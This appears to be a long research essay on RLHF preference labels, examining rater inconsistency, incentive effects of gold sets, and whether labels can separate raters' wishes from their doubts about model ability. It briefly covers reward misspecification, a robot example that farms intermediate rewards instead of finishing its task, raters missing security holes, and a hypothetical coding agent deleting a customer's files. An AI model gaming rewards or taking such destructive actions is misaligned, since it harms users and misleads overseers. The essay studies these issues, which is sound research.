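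The table can't show how common non-attitudes are, because it contains only people who changed their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they had to interpret each case without knowing what the person was thinking. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases of greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes.

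Their estimates of how often people are inconsistent need similar care. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the rate was 55% across nearly 44,000 pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response to the same prompt. In most of the others, the person scored two different responses to one prompt and may have had good reason to score them differently.

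In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. This is a cleaner test than the one on PRISM, but it uses only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

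### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

For their most striking result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and asked how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of her ratings were drawn at random

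A ratio well below 1 means a rater treats requests on one theme more alike than requests in general. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict how much her ratings will vary. Most people scored below 1, so their ratings were at least somewhat consistent within themes. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences between people, so an employer couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by asking about their background.

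People with ratios below the median rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than those with ratios above it. If inconsistency were only random error, it would push some ratings up and others down, leaving the two groups with similar averages. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

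However, the ratio doesn't measure whether someone would give the same answer twice. Suppose five requests about weapons range from a question about hunting licences to a plan for a bomb. Someone who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a variance of 800. If random groups of her ratings vary just as much, her ratio is 1, and she counts as no more consistent than chance. Someone who rates all five 90 has a ratio of 0. The first person may be paying more attention to the differences between the requests.

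It is also unclear how many of the reversals came from inconsistency. In the simulation behind the result, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't obvious how these counts lead to the figure of 18.6%. Any change in who does the rating will reverse some close verdicts, so a random half of the raters would be the natural comparison.

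Still, the result shows that a seemingly routine decision about data quality can change what a model learns to treat as harmful. Consistent raters were stricter, but that doesn't show their verdicts were right, since a person can be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

### Consistent answers about feasibility

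Consistency checks are good at catching people who have no real preference to report, but they can't show which question a consistent person is answering. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". It applies equally to a rater who always reads "better" as "better for this model to attempt". She would give the same label next month, with different wording and with the responses swapped. Her label would pass these tests as a genuine preference, although it depends on her estimate of what the model can do.

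If a developer repeated the shop owner's comparison after she learned that the model had improved, she would probably switch from the list to the program. The check over time could then wrongly count her as having no settled view, even though her wish hadn't changed. Repeating the question within a day or two, before she learns anything new about the model, would avoid this mistake.

The wording of a question can also determine which judgment people should make. In a small follow-up survey, Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether "an accurate and helpful response" to a request would be harmful. People who follow that wording assume the model succeeds, so their doubts about its abilities should not affect their ratings. Another item asked how much people liked an answer, without including that assumption.

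### Survey respondents or content moderators?

Developers rarely let raters decide what "better" means. Lambert describes how a company that buys preference data first agrees on instructions with the vendor that employs the raters. These are long documents that set priorities and give rules for unusual cases. A typical contract might then run for six weeks, with new labels arriving weekly. The two companies use the first weeks to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early labels than of the later ones. The labels it keeps therefore come from people who have had some practice at giving the buyer what it asked for.

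D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments, as in a survey, and use the result to determine what a model may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in defining whose opinions the labels should represent and checking that a question measures what it is meant to. They also read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a model has learned.

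A survey researcher wants respondents' own opinions, and instructions that push them toward one answer spoil the data. A content moderator, by contrast, should apply the platform's rules even when she dislikes them. A label that follows the rater's own opinion instead of the instructions is therefore useful information in a survey but a mistake in moderation. Whether a rater should give her own opinion or apply someone else's standard depends on her role, and statistical analysis of the labels can't determine what that role should be.

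Published guidelines show that instructions can decide much of a label in advance. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on training models that handle images as well as text, separates helpfulness from safety. Raters who score helpfulness must "focus solely on the quality, clarity, and completeness of the information provided" and ignore any possible harm. They should give 0 out of 3 to a response that lacks depth and detail.

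Raters who follow these rules all give a bare "I can't do that" a 0. A rater might think that the model can't do the task and that admitting it is the best available response, but her score can't show this. The same 0 given in a free choice might show that she dislikes such admissions, but here it shows that she read the guidelines. The guidelines also focus her on what the response contains, so her score can reflect little of any doubt she has about whether the model could produce another like it.

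A researcher can reduce those doubts by withholding information. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) asked people to score responses to work tasks from 1 to 9, where 9 meant above-average quality for a human worker, without telling them that AI models had written the responses. Someone who assumes a person wrote a report has no reason to adjust her score for what a chatbot can do. The scale also gave everyone a fixed standard, whereas the people who trained virtual dogs seemed to adjust theirs to each dog's record. The study collected scores to evaluate models rather than train them, but developers could also withhold the source and set a fixed standard when they collect training labels.

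Small details of the screen also affect labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course on survey methods, describes an experiment in which people marked between 52% and 59% of items as offensive, depending on which of five versions of the labelling task they used.

Instructions can also produce non-attitudes. Android Authority reported that Google had changed its policy for people who rated responses from its Gemini model. Raters who lacked the expertise to judge a technical answer were now to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked it. Google replied that raters do many kinds of work and don't only judge an answer's content. This is partly fair, since someone who knows no chemistry can still tell whether an answer is well organised. But if the reward model is trained on the label without the note, it may learn to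 treat good organisation as a sign of correct chemistry.

Many raters judge conversations that they didn't start. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that people working on OpenAI's models read real users' ChatGPT prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. If a rater picks the list of steps for a stranger's database, she may be guessing what the stranger wants, what the stranger could safely handle, or what her instructions say about such requests. If users rated the answers to their own questions, that would remove some of the guesswork, but Lambert notes a worry that people who write the prompts may reward answers that flatter them.

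### Pay and pre-approved answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* excluded and replaced about 43% of its initial data to filter out careless work. Some participants had failed attention checks, while others had rushed, contradicted themselves or given nearly the same score to everything. Excluding people for near-identical scores probably caught many who weren't reading, but it could also remove someone who found the responses equally good.

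Employers often check raters' work with a gold set, a group of items whose answers they have approved in advance. Eckman and colleagues list this among better practices, along with monitoring in real time how well raters agree. Both checks make sense when a task has a correct answer, but when raters are asked for a preference, the checks give them a reason to report the employer's or other raters' preference instead of their own.

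Suppose our rater prefers the program but thinks there is a probability m that the approved answer is the list. A share c of her items are hidden checks, and failing one costs her L in lost work. By marking the list instead of the program, she can expect to save

c × L × (2m − 1)

Suppose one item in twenty is a check, a failure costs her $20, and she is 80% sure that the employer wants the list (m = 0.8). Guessing the employer's answer then gains her 0.05 × $20 × 0.6 = $0.60 per item on average, which may be a good part of what she earns for the item. Rarer checks lower the amount, but she still gains by guessing whenever m is above one half. Since she can't tell which items are checks, she has the same reason to guess on all of them.

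While her label hardly changes the model, a few failed checks could cost her next week's work.

Rewarding agreement with other raters has a similar effect. Suppose three people label each pair, and the employer keeps those who usually side with the majority. If 70% of raters prefer the list and the other two people labeling a pair do so honestly, a rater will be in the majority 51% of the time if she marks the program and 91% of the time if she marks the list. If every rater chose the label more likely to match the majority, they would all mark the list. The data would not show that 30% preferred the program, and the employer might take the perfect agreement as proof of high quality.

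The source of the approved answers therefore matters. The employer's engineers may know that the current model writes database programs badly, and approve the list for that reason. A rater who learns the pattern will mark the list whatever she thinks of the model. Her label then accounts for feasibility, but it relies on the engineers' estimate instead of her own. Their estimate may well be more accurate, but it could keep affecting labels after the model improves, because raters will go on matching the old answers until somebody updates them. If the employer's guidelines favor completeness instead, the same pressure would lead a rater to mark the ambitious program even if she doubts the model can write it.

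Reports on working conditions suggest that many raters have reason to worry about these checks. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, covers unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, inadequate training and loss of access to work. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cited reports that some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing responses from Bard, as Gemini was then called, at great speed. The workforce now includes more specialised people, but they may need the money just as much. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market.

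These reports provide better evidence of the pressure on raters than of its effect on labels. Nobody appears to have measured how often paid raters mark the response they think the employer wants over the one they prefer. Unclear metrics might even weaken the incentive to do so. A rater who has no idea which answer the employer approved has an m of one half and gains nothing by guessing. She may then go by her own opinion or choose whichever response is quicker to check.

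Some workers save effort by handing the work to an AI. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. If their work included comparing responses, the resulting labels would express neither what the worker wished for nor what she thought the model could do. These labels might also pass a consistency check more easily than honest ones, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than the human raters in their study did.

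An employer can check for careless work without rewarding guesses about taste. It could limit the approved answers to pairs that anyone who read them would get right, such as a sensible reply beside one that repeats the prompt. If raters know this, they can pass every check by paying attention and lose nothing by giving their own opinion on the rest.

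## Can wishes and feasibility judgments be separated using labels alone?

Suppose every label is a rater's own considered choice, because the employer has weeded out careless work and stopped rewarding guesses. A developer could collect millions of these labels and still not know whether raters wish for modest responses or doubt that the model can manage ambitious ones. This is a problem of identifiability, which means whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation.

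### Two raters with identical labels

Write the score behind a rater's choices as the sum of two terms:

score(A) = w(A) + f(A)

Here w(A) is her wish for A, and f(A) is her adjustment for feasibility, which is zero if she has no doubts about A. If both terms can take any value for each response, a developer can add 5 to w(A), subtract 5 from f(A), and predict the same labels.

On a single pair of responses, the shop owner's labels matched those of a rater who disliked automatic programs. The match can extend to every pair. Suppose there is a third response, a short script that moves the records but leaves the checking to her:

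| Response | First rater's wish | First rater's adjustment | Second rater's wish | Second rater's adjustment | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 10 | −7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Script | 8 | −3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| List of steps | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The two raters' wishes rank the program, the script and the list in opposite orders. Yet both raters pick the program over the list 5% of the time, the program over the script 12% of the time, and the script over the list 27% of the time.

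It seems reasonable to assume that doubt can only lower a score, but this alone doesn't narrow down the rater's wishes. Only gaps between scores matter, so a developer can raise every wish by the same amount until all the adjustments needed to explain the labels are negative. The assumption is more useful if the developer also knows of one response that nobody doubts, such as the list. Then the rater's wish for the program can be at most 3 points below the wish for the list, though it could also be equal or much higher.

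Developers could better separate wishes from feasibility judgments by assuming that some detail affects only one of them. For example, a rater might score two programs that do the same job, one in a common programming language and one in a rare language that she thinks models handle badly. If she cares only whether the program works, the gap between the scores measures her extra doubt about the rare language. But she may also prefer the common language because it's easier to find someone to maintain the program, and developers can't tell from her labels whether she does.

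### Goals and expectations in economics

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's goals from a series of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that choices reveal only differences in total value, meaning the immediate reward plus whatever the person expects to follow. They count 75 independent numbers that can be learned from behaviour in a world with 25 states and four actions, but 2,576 are needed to describe the person's goals, beliefs and patience.

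Two rewards can therefore fit the same behaviour but assign different values once circumstances change. The shop owner and the rater who disliked automatic programs gave the same labels until the model improved. The program then became worth 8.5 to the shop owner but stayed at 2.5 for the rater. Rawat and Rust describe a family of rewards that are equivalent in one environment but not in another.

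They also point out that setting the reward to the logarithm of each choice probability always gives a perfect fit. A reward model's accuracy in predicting new labels is therefore no evidence that its scores measure wishes.

Economists often get around the problem by assuming they already know either people's beliefs or their goals. Many assume that the beliefs are correct and estimate only the goals. Others assume the goals and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention research that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances with each kind of serve, which was possible because the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game.

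Neither assumption fits raters very well. Developers collect labels because they don't know what raters want, and they have little reason to think raters correctly judge what a changing model can do.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behaviour in terms of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases and false beliefs. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

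A rater who always marks the list of steps may want the list and choose what she wants. Or she may have no preference and mark lists anyway, or she may hate lists and reliably choose what she hates. All three explanations predict her labels perfectly, and watching her in more situations wouldn't rule any of them out.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, can't distinguish someone's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds almost nothing to this length. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person would be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all her biases. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely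 to want and what counts as a roughly rational choice.

This is less discouraging for feedback labels than it sounds, because most people would accept that raters usually choose what they think is best. That assumption rules out the rater who picks what she hates, but it doesn't separate the two raters in the table, who are both sensible. To tell them apart, developers also need to know something about what each believes the model can do. They could ask the raters, but they would then have to assume that the answers are sincere.

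A developer who can't remove the ambiguity can choose what performs best under the least favourable reward that fits the feedback, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With the improved model, the program was worth either 8.5 or 2.5 and the list 6, so this rule selects the list. The list scores 2.5 points less than the program if the rater wanted a working program all along, but 3.5 points more if she didn't. The rule needs some limit on which rewards are possible, because every choice has a terrible worst case if any reward might be the true one, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

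### Recovering a goal from someone with false beliefs

The most encouraging result is the theorem behind the bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a rater satisfies two axioms, her labels can reveal her rewards even when V, her estimate of what follows a clip, is wrong.

The first axiom is that one reward function r describes what she wants in the long run. Let ℓ and m be two lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to endless futures. Writing ≽ for "is at least as good as", the axiom requires that

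ℓ ≽ m exactly when E_ℓ[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] ≥ E_m[Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

where E is the average over the futures in a lottery. (Endless sums can be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy discount later rewards slightly and let the discount shrink toward nothing.)

The second axiom connects clips to futures. It requires one imagined policy π, and one imagined set of rules P for how the world works, such that for any clips h and k

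h ≽_clip k exactly when L(h) ≽ L(k)

Here L(h) is the lottery over futures that begin with clip h and continue according to π and P, so she prefers a clip when she prefers the future she imagines after it. She must also believe that a clip has no permanent effect on how often the system visits each state. But π and P can both be false.

Under these axioms, the alignment theorem has two parts. First, some r and V account for all her comparisons between clips:

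h ≽_clip k exactly when Σ_h r + V(last state of h) ≥ Σ_k r + V(last state of k)

Second, if any pair of functions r and V accounts for all the labels, that r also ranks the endless futures correctly. Developers can fit both functions to the labels, discard V, and train the system on r.

The proof relies on comparing clips that end in the same state, so V cancels and the rater's choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. Comparing single steps shows which rewards are larger, and comparing longer clips shows by how much. Suppose the best possible step has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0. If the rater prefers ten repetitions of some other step to a clip with six of the best and four of the worst, that step's reward is more than 0.6. If the rater prefers a clip with seven of the best and three of the worst to the ten repetitions, the step's reward is less than 0.7.

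Once developers know the rewards, they can learn about V from choices between clips with different endings. The theory also allows clips with no steps, which Marklund and Van Roy treat as bare states. A choice between two bare states depends only on V. A choice between a bare state and a longer clip puts V on the same scale as the rewards, because it shows how much reward would make up for ending in a worse state.

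### Two raters who disagree about walls

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. Both thought the robot would move one step closer nine times in ten and otherwise stay put. The first rater knew the walls were solid, while the second believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side.

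The reward was 1 for each step spent in the goal corner and 0 elsewhere, so V depends on how many steps the robot is expected to waste on the way. The expected number is the distance divided by 0.9. Counting being in the goal corner already as zero, the raters' estimates are:

| Robot's position | V with solid walls | V with wrap-around |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Top left corner | −4.4 | −1.1 |
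| Bottom left corner | −8.9 | −2.2 |

Suppose one clip ends in the centre, another ends in the bottom left corner, and neither passes through the goal. One rater picks the clip that ends in the centre 99% of the time, while another picks the clip that ends in the corner 90% of the time.

When Marklund and Van Roy fitted r and V together, they recovered the same reward from both raters. With three-step clips, it took roughly 15,000 comparisons per rater to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. They had made the task harder by removing every pair of clips that ended in the same square. Learning slowed considerably when they multiplied the first rater's estimates of the future by two, four or eight, and sped up when they used only pairs with a shared ending. The experiment shows that the method works if people choose according to the formula,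 but it didn't test whether they do, because the raters were computer programs that followed the formula exactly.

Fitting the rewards alone can rank two actions in the wrong order. In another of their examples, one action earns 0 and a second earns 0.5, but the first clip ends in a state worth 1 and the second in a state worth −1. The first clip leads by 1.5 points in total, so the rater picks it 82% of the time. If developers show raters that pair often enough and leave out V, they will conclude that the first action earns the higher reward.

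Even a small mistake of this kind can matter. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple case in which slightly confusing what a person wants for its own sake with what she wants as a means leads to very bad behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a treasure, which ends the task, and half a point each time it crosses a useful square on the way. It can earn more by crossing the square 21 times than by reaching the treasure.

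### Where the theorem stops

The second axiom requires a rater's beliefs to stay the same throughout labeling. If she gains confidence in the robot halfway through, no single V will fit all her labels. Pairs that share an ending would be unaffected, because her estimate cancels within each comparison, whatever its value.

That protection fails if the clips change what she expects the robot to do next. Suppose two clips end at the same junction, but the robot stumbles there in one and walks there smoothly in the other. She may expect more falls after the first. Her estimate of the future then depends on the whole clip, and V no longer cancels. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to raters who learn from what they see, but haven't done so.

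A rater's doubt about whether the system could repeat the clip is a more basic problem. In the cliff road example from Dandekar and colleagues, the rater who doubted the car valued another attempt at the cliff road at −5 and the long road at 6. Both roads end at the same place, so V cancels and the method attributes the entire 11-point gap to the rewards. Developers then conclude that she dislikes the cliff road. Comparing clips with a shared ending removes her beliefs about what comes later, but the method still treats her doubt about the car as part of her goal.

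Chat answers create a further difficulty, which Marklund and Van Roy do not discuss but which seems to follow from their formula. After a model has answered a prompt, the state is the conversation so far, including the answer. Two different answers therefore never end in the same state. Each has a score of

r(prompt, answer) + V(prompt, answer)

and both terms depend on the same text. A developer can move any amount from one to the other without changing a single predicted label, just as with the two raters at the start. If the conversation ends there, V is zero, but any doubt about whether the model could write such an answer reliably is still mixed in with r.

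In theory, having raters judge bare states could separate wishes from feasibility judgments. A rater would judge how promising each conversation looks from that point on, ignoring what she thought of the answer that led to it. But developers normally ask a different question, and people might find it hard to set the answer aside.

Wishes and feasibility judgments look easier to separate in long agent tasks. Two coding agents might produce identical versions of a program by different routes, one of them after deleting a customer's files and restoring them. If a rater judges the program's future only from its present state, she expects the same of both versions, so her choice between the agents shows which route she prefers. But she may trust the careless agent less with later work, and then her choice also reflects what she expects that agent to do.

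### What developers would have to know about a rater's beliefs

If labels alone can't separate wishes from feasibility judgments, developers could try to add information about what raters believe. Dandekar and colleagues mention earlier methods that estimate people's beliefs about how an environment works. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider raters who misunderstand what an AI system has done. They start from an early experiment in which people sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know what a rater thought she saw, they can treat her praise as praise for grasping the ball.

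In their theory, a rater cares about certain features of the system's behaviour, and R(i) is how much she likes feature i. The behaviour actually contains an amount λ(i) of each feature, while she believes it contains ε(i). So

what the behaviour is worth to her = Σ λ(i) R(i)

the score she gives it = Σ ε(i) R(i)

Developers have to know which features matter to the rater, how to measure them in any behaviour, and what she believes about each example she judges. They can then solve for R if her beliefs vary enough across the examples. Lang and Forré call the model of her beliefs complete if her scores determine the worth of every possible behaviour.

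One of their examples is about code with security holes. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a program with a hole she doesn't notice. If she never notices any holes, her scores contain no information about them, and a reward that favours holes fits the scores as well as one that penalises them. Now suppose she spots the hole in an otherwise similar program and gives it −3. Developers can infer that a hole lowers her score by 8 points and correct the first program's score to −3 as well. This works even if she keeps missing some holes, provided that developers know when she misses them.

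Nobody has a full description of a rater's beliefs, so Lang and Forré allow developers to use a substitute model of them if it is complete and flexible enough to represent every combination of goals and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. To imitate a rater's blind spots, developers could prompt that AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it.

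Their theory covers mistaken beliefs about what a system did, whereas a feasibility-adjusted label depends on what the rater thinks it can do. The same algebra could be useful for both. Suppose a working program leads the list of steps by a points in the rater's wishes, and a failed one leads it by b, which will be negative. If she thinks the program works with probability q, its lead in her labels is

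qa + (1 − q)b

To determine both a and b, developers need leads that the shop owner gave at two different known values of q. Her labels showed a lead of −3.5 points when she put q at 0.5 and +1 when she put it at 0.8. The only solution is a = 4 and b = −11, so she wishes for the program but avoids it because a failure would be so bad. If developers had overestimated both of her beliefs by 0.1, they would have found a = 2.5, which still shows that she wanted the program but understates how much.

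## Which questions and experiments would tell them apart?

Developers could separate the shop owner's wish from her doubts if they knew how likely she thought the program was to work. The simplest way to find out is to ask her. Market researchers have asked customers similar questions for decades and found that people can often say both what they want from a service and what they would settle for, though the answers depend heavily on the format of the question.

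### What customers want, expect and accept

*The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service* (Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman, 1993) describes four standards that John Miller proposed in 1977. A customer's ideal standard is the performance she wishes for, her expected standard is what she thinks likely, her deserved standard reflects what she has put in, and her minimum tolerable standard is the least she will accept. A hotel guest might wish for silence, expect some traffic noise, feel she deserves a quiet room because she paid extra, and tolerate anything that lets her sleep. In these terms, a rater's wish is an ideal, and her belief about what a model can do is an expectation.

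People may not judge purely by any one of these standards. *Modeling Consumer Satisfaction Processes Using Experience-Based Norms* (Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins, 1983) proposed that customers compare a brand with a norm drawn from experience. This norm is what the brand should provide to meet their needs, limited by what they believe is possible from the brands they know. A guest who has never stayed in a silent city hotel won't rate one lower for a little noise, though she would still like silence. Similarly, a rater who describes a good answer may leave out anything she has never seen a chatbot do.

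Zeithaml and colleagues held 16 focus groups with customers of insurers, hotels, repair firms and a truck-leasing company. Customers described the service they hoped for and a lower level they would accept. One participant said, "your expectations don't change but your tolerance changes". The researchers proposed that customers who predict poor service will accept less, while their hopes change slowly. If raters are similar, hearing that a model performs poorly should lower what they accept from it more than what they wish for.

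Focus groups are better at suggesting ideas like this than at testing them. The separation between hopes and predictions is also incomplete, because Zeithaml and colleagues define the hoped-for level as a blend of what customers think can be and what they think should be. They also propose that past experience and a company's promises raise both hopes and predictions. So news that a model has improved might make raters both want and expect more from it.

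Other studies suggest that the standards overlap but differ. Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins (1987), in *Expectations and Norms in Models of Consumer Satisfaction*, questioned people before and after they used a product or service. Norms based on the typical product or the best brand explained satisfaction better than predictions about the brand itself, and the norms were only moderately correlated. Zeithaml and colleagues also cite a 1988 study by David Tse and Peter Wilton, in which ideals and predictions each had a separate relationship with satisfaction.

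The format of the question affects how well people keep the standards apart. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1994), in *Alternative Scales for Measuring Service Quality*, sent questionnaires to 12,470 customers of four companies and got 3,069 back. Some customers gave separate ratings for the minimum service they would accept, the service they desired and the service they received. Others compared the service they received directly with each of the two standards. Depending on the company, 0.6% to 2.7% of customers who gave separate ratings contradicted themselves at least once, for example by putting their minimum above their desired level, compared with 8.6% to 18.2% of those who made direct comparisons.

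The formats also led to opposite conclusions. Customers who directly compared the retail chain's reliability with the level they desired put it slightly above that level. Those who rated actual and desired reliability separately put it 1.6 points below on a nine-point scale. Parasuraman and colleagues trust the separate ratings more because service seldom exceeds what people want in nearly every respect.

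This is good evidence that separate questions are clearer than a single question that makes people do the comparison in their heads. It is weaker evidence that people had two distinct standards in mind beforehand, because adjacent columns headed "minimum" and "desired" show the customer which number should be higher. Caruana, Ewing and Ramaseshan (2000), in *Assessment of the three-column format SERVQUAL*, tested the three-column questionnaire on six groups and found that the ratings of actual performance contributed most to the results, which made them doubt the value of the expectations columns.

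Questions about an ideal can also be too easy. The trade publication CXM (2016) notes that customers often give uniformly high scores when rating what they expect of "excellent service". Most raters would likewise say yes if asked whether they would like a program that never fails. Choosing between that program and an equally reliable list of steps would require them to give something up. *Idealistic, realistic, and unrealistic expectations of pharmacological treatment*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, comes close to this approach. Its researchers asked what patients would like "if you had the option", such as fewer pills, and asked separately how well they thought their medication worked.

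### Changing how people choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether changing a labelling task could lead people with the same goals to make different choices. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van loses points as it moves and gains 50 for reaching its destination, then compared pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring, they could calculate which clip had the higher partial return (the points earned within the clip) and which had the lower regret (the points lost through poor decisions).

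They tried to move people toward one rule or the other in three ways: displaying the relevant numbers, training people to use the rule, and changing only the question. The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule without and with each change.

| Change | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
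| Training in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| A new question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept, because developers can't calculate such numbers without knowing what the rater wants. A model's success rate doesn't have this problem, since a developer can count how often the model's database programs work without knowing whether the shop owner wants one.

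Training taught people to calculate either partial return or regret and gave them feedback on practice pairs. Those who learned partial return rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who learned regret. Yet about three-quarters of the choices in each group matched the rule, so people will evidently apply a rule they only partly agree with. Training can therefore make raters answer the question a developer has in mind, but it can't show which question they would have answered without it.

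Part of this effect may come from the wording of the questions. The trained groups saw questions that named their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The groups may also have differed in who remained after the researchers removed people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. They removed 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the group that learned regret.

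When people then played a new game about a spaceship, training in partial return still affected their choices but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect tiredness, since people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused. There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's choices already matched regret.

The new questions had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would give more weight to where the van ended up, but the only significant shift was toward regret, which doesn't depend on luck. Developers therefore can't assume that raters will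 interpret a question as its writer intended.

These results need some caution because the study of wording excluded 33 of 60 people. Its statistical tests also treated the roughly 400 choices in each group as independent, although only nine people made them, so the p-values are probably too small.

The most relevant result is that the "immediate outcomes" question had only a modest effect. It implied that people should ignore what would happen after the clip, yet their choices still depended on it. Telling raters to assume that a model is reliable will probably remove only some of their doubts. None of the experiments varied how well the van could drive, so they don't separate wishes from feasibility judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of labels, each under a different rule, because together they would contain more information than one set.

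### A design for feedback labels

A developer could adapt these methods to chatbot responses, starting with the choice of pairs. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only if the paired responses differ in the relevant way. They found that responses sampled at random from many models differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the request. A developer studying ambition should therefore deliberately pair each ambitious response with a modest one that is equally clear and polished.

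The developer could then ask raters three questions about each pair:

- Suppose you could have either response, and it would work every time. Which would you choose?
- Which response should we train this model to give?
- If this model attempted each of these for 100 people with similar requests, how many attempts would succeed?

The rater's answer to the reliability question shows what she wishes for, as far as she can set her doubts aside. In answering the training question, she may consider what the model can do. The third question measures what she believes the model can do, and it should specify whether she is judging the model as it is now or as it will be after training.

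Raters' estimates of success aren't enough to answer the question. Someone who dislikes automatic programs may persuade herself that they usually fail, so her low estimate would result from her preference rather than cause it. To rule this out, the developer has to change what raters believe and see whether their labels change too.

An experiment could vary what raters believe about a model's ability without deceiving them. Suppose a developer plans to train two models, one that completes 4 in 10 database programs and another that completes 9 in 10. All raters see the same two responses. Half learn that their labels will train the weaker model, and half learn that their labels will train the stronger one. Each group also sees its model's true success rate. The developer then uses the labels as promised. A further group could read about a model that their labels won't train, to check whether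 learning a model's success rate merely makes raters bolder or more cautious in general.

The news has to shift the shop owner's estimate enough to change which choice is better. With the values from the earlier example, raising her estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 raises her chance of picking the program only from 3% to 12%. A developer who tested only a change this small could easily conclude that she dislikes programs.

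The developer can also vary whether the labels are used for training. It would tell a random half of the raters that their labels will train the model, and the other half that their labels are only for a study of how people choose. It must then keep the second group's labels out of training. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) counts an answer as consequential only if the respondent thinks it might influence the outcome and expects to pay for that outcome. Raters normally don't expect to pay, so telling them that their labels will train the model meets only part of this definition. The developer should also ask raters afterwards whether they believed what they were told.

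Some pairs should come up again a day or two later, to find raters with no settled view.

Finally, raters could write a better answer, or describe one in a sentence if they can't write code. The shop owner might ask for a program that copies the records first and stops at the first error. That would suggest she wants the job automated but fears damage, which she couldn't express by choosing between the original responses. A rater who dislikes automation would be more likely to improve the list.

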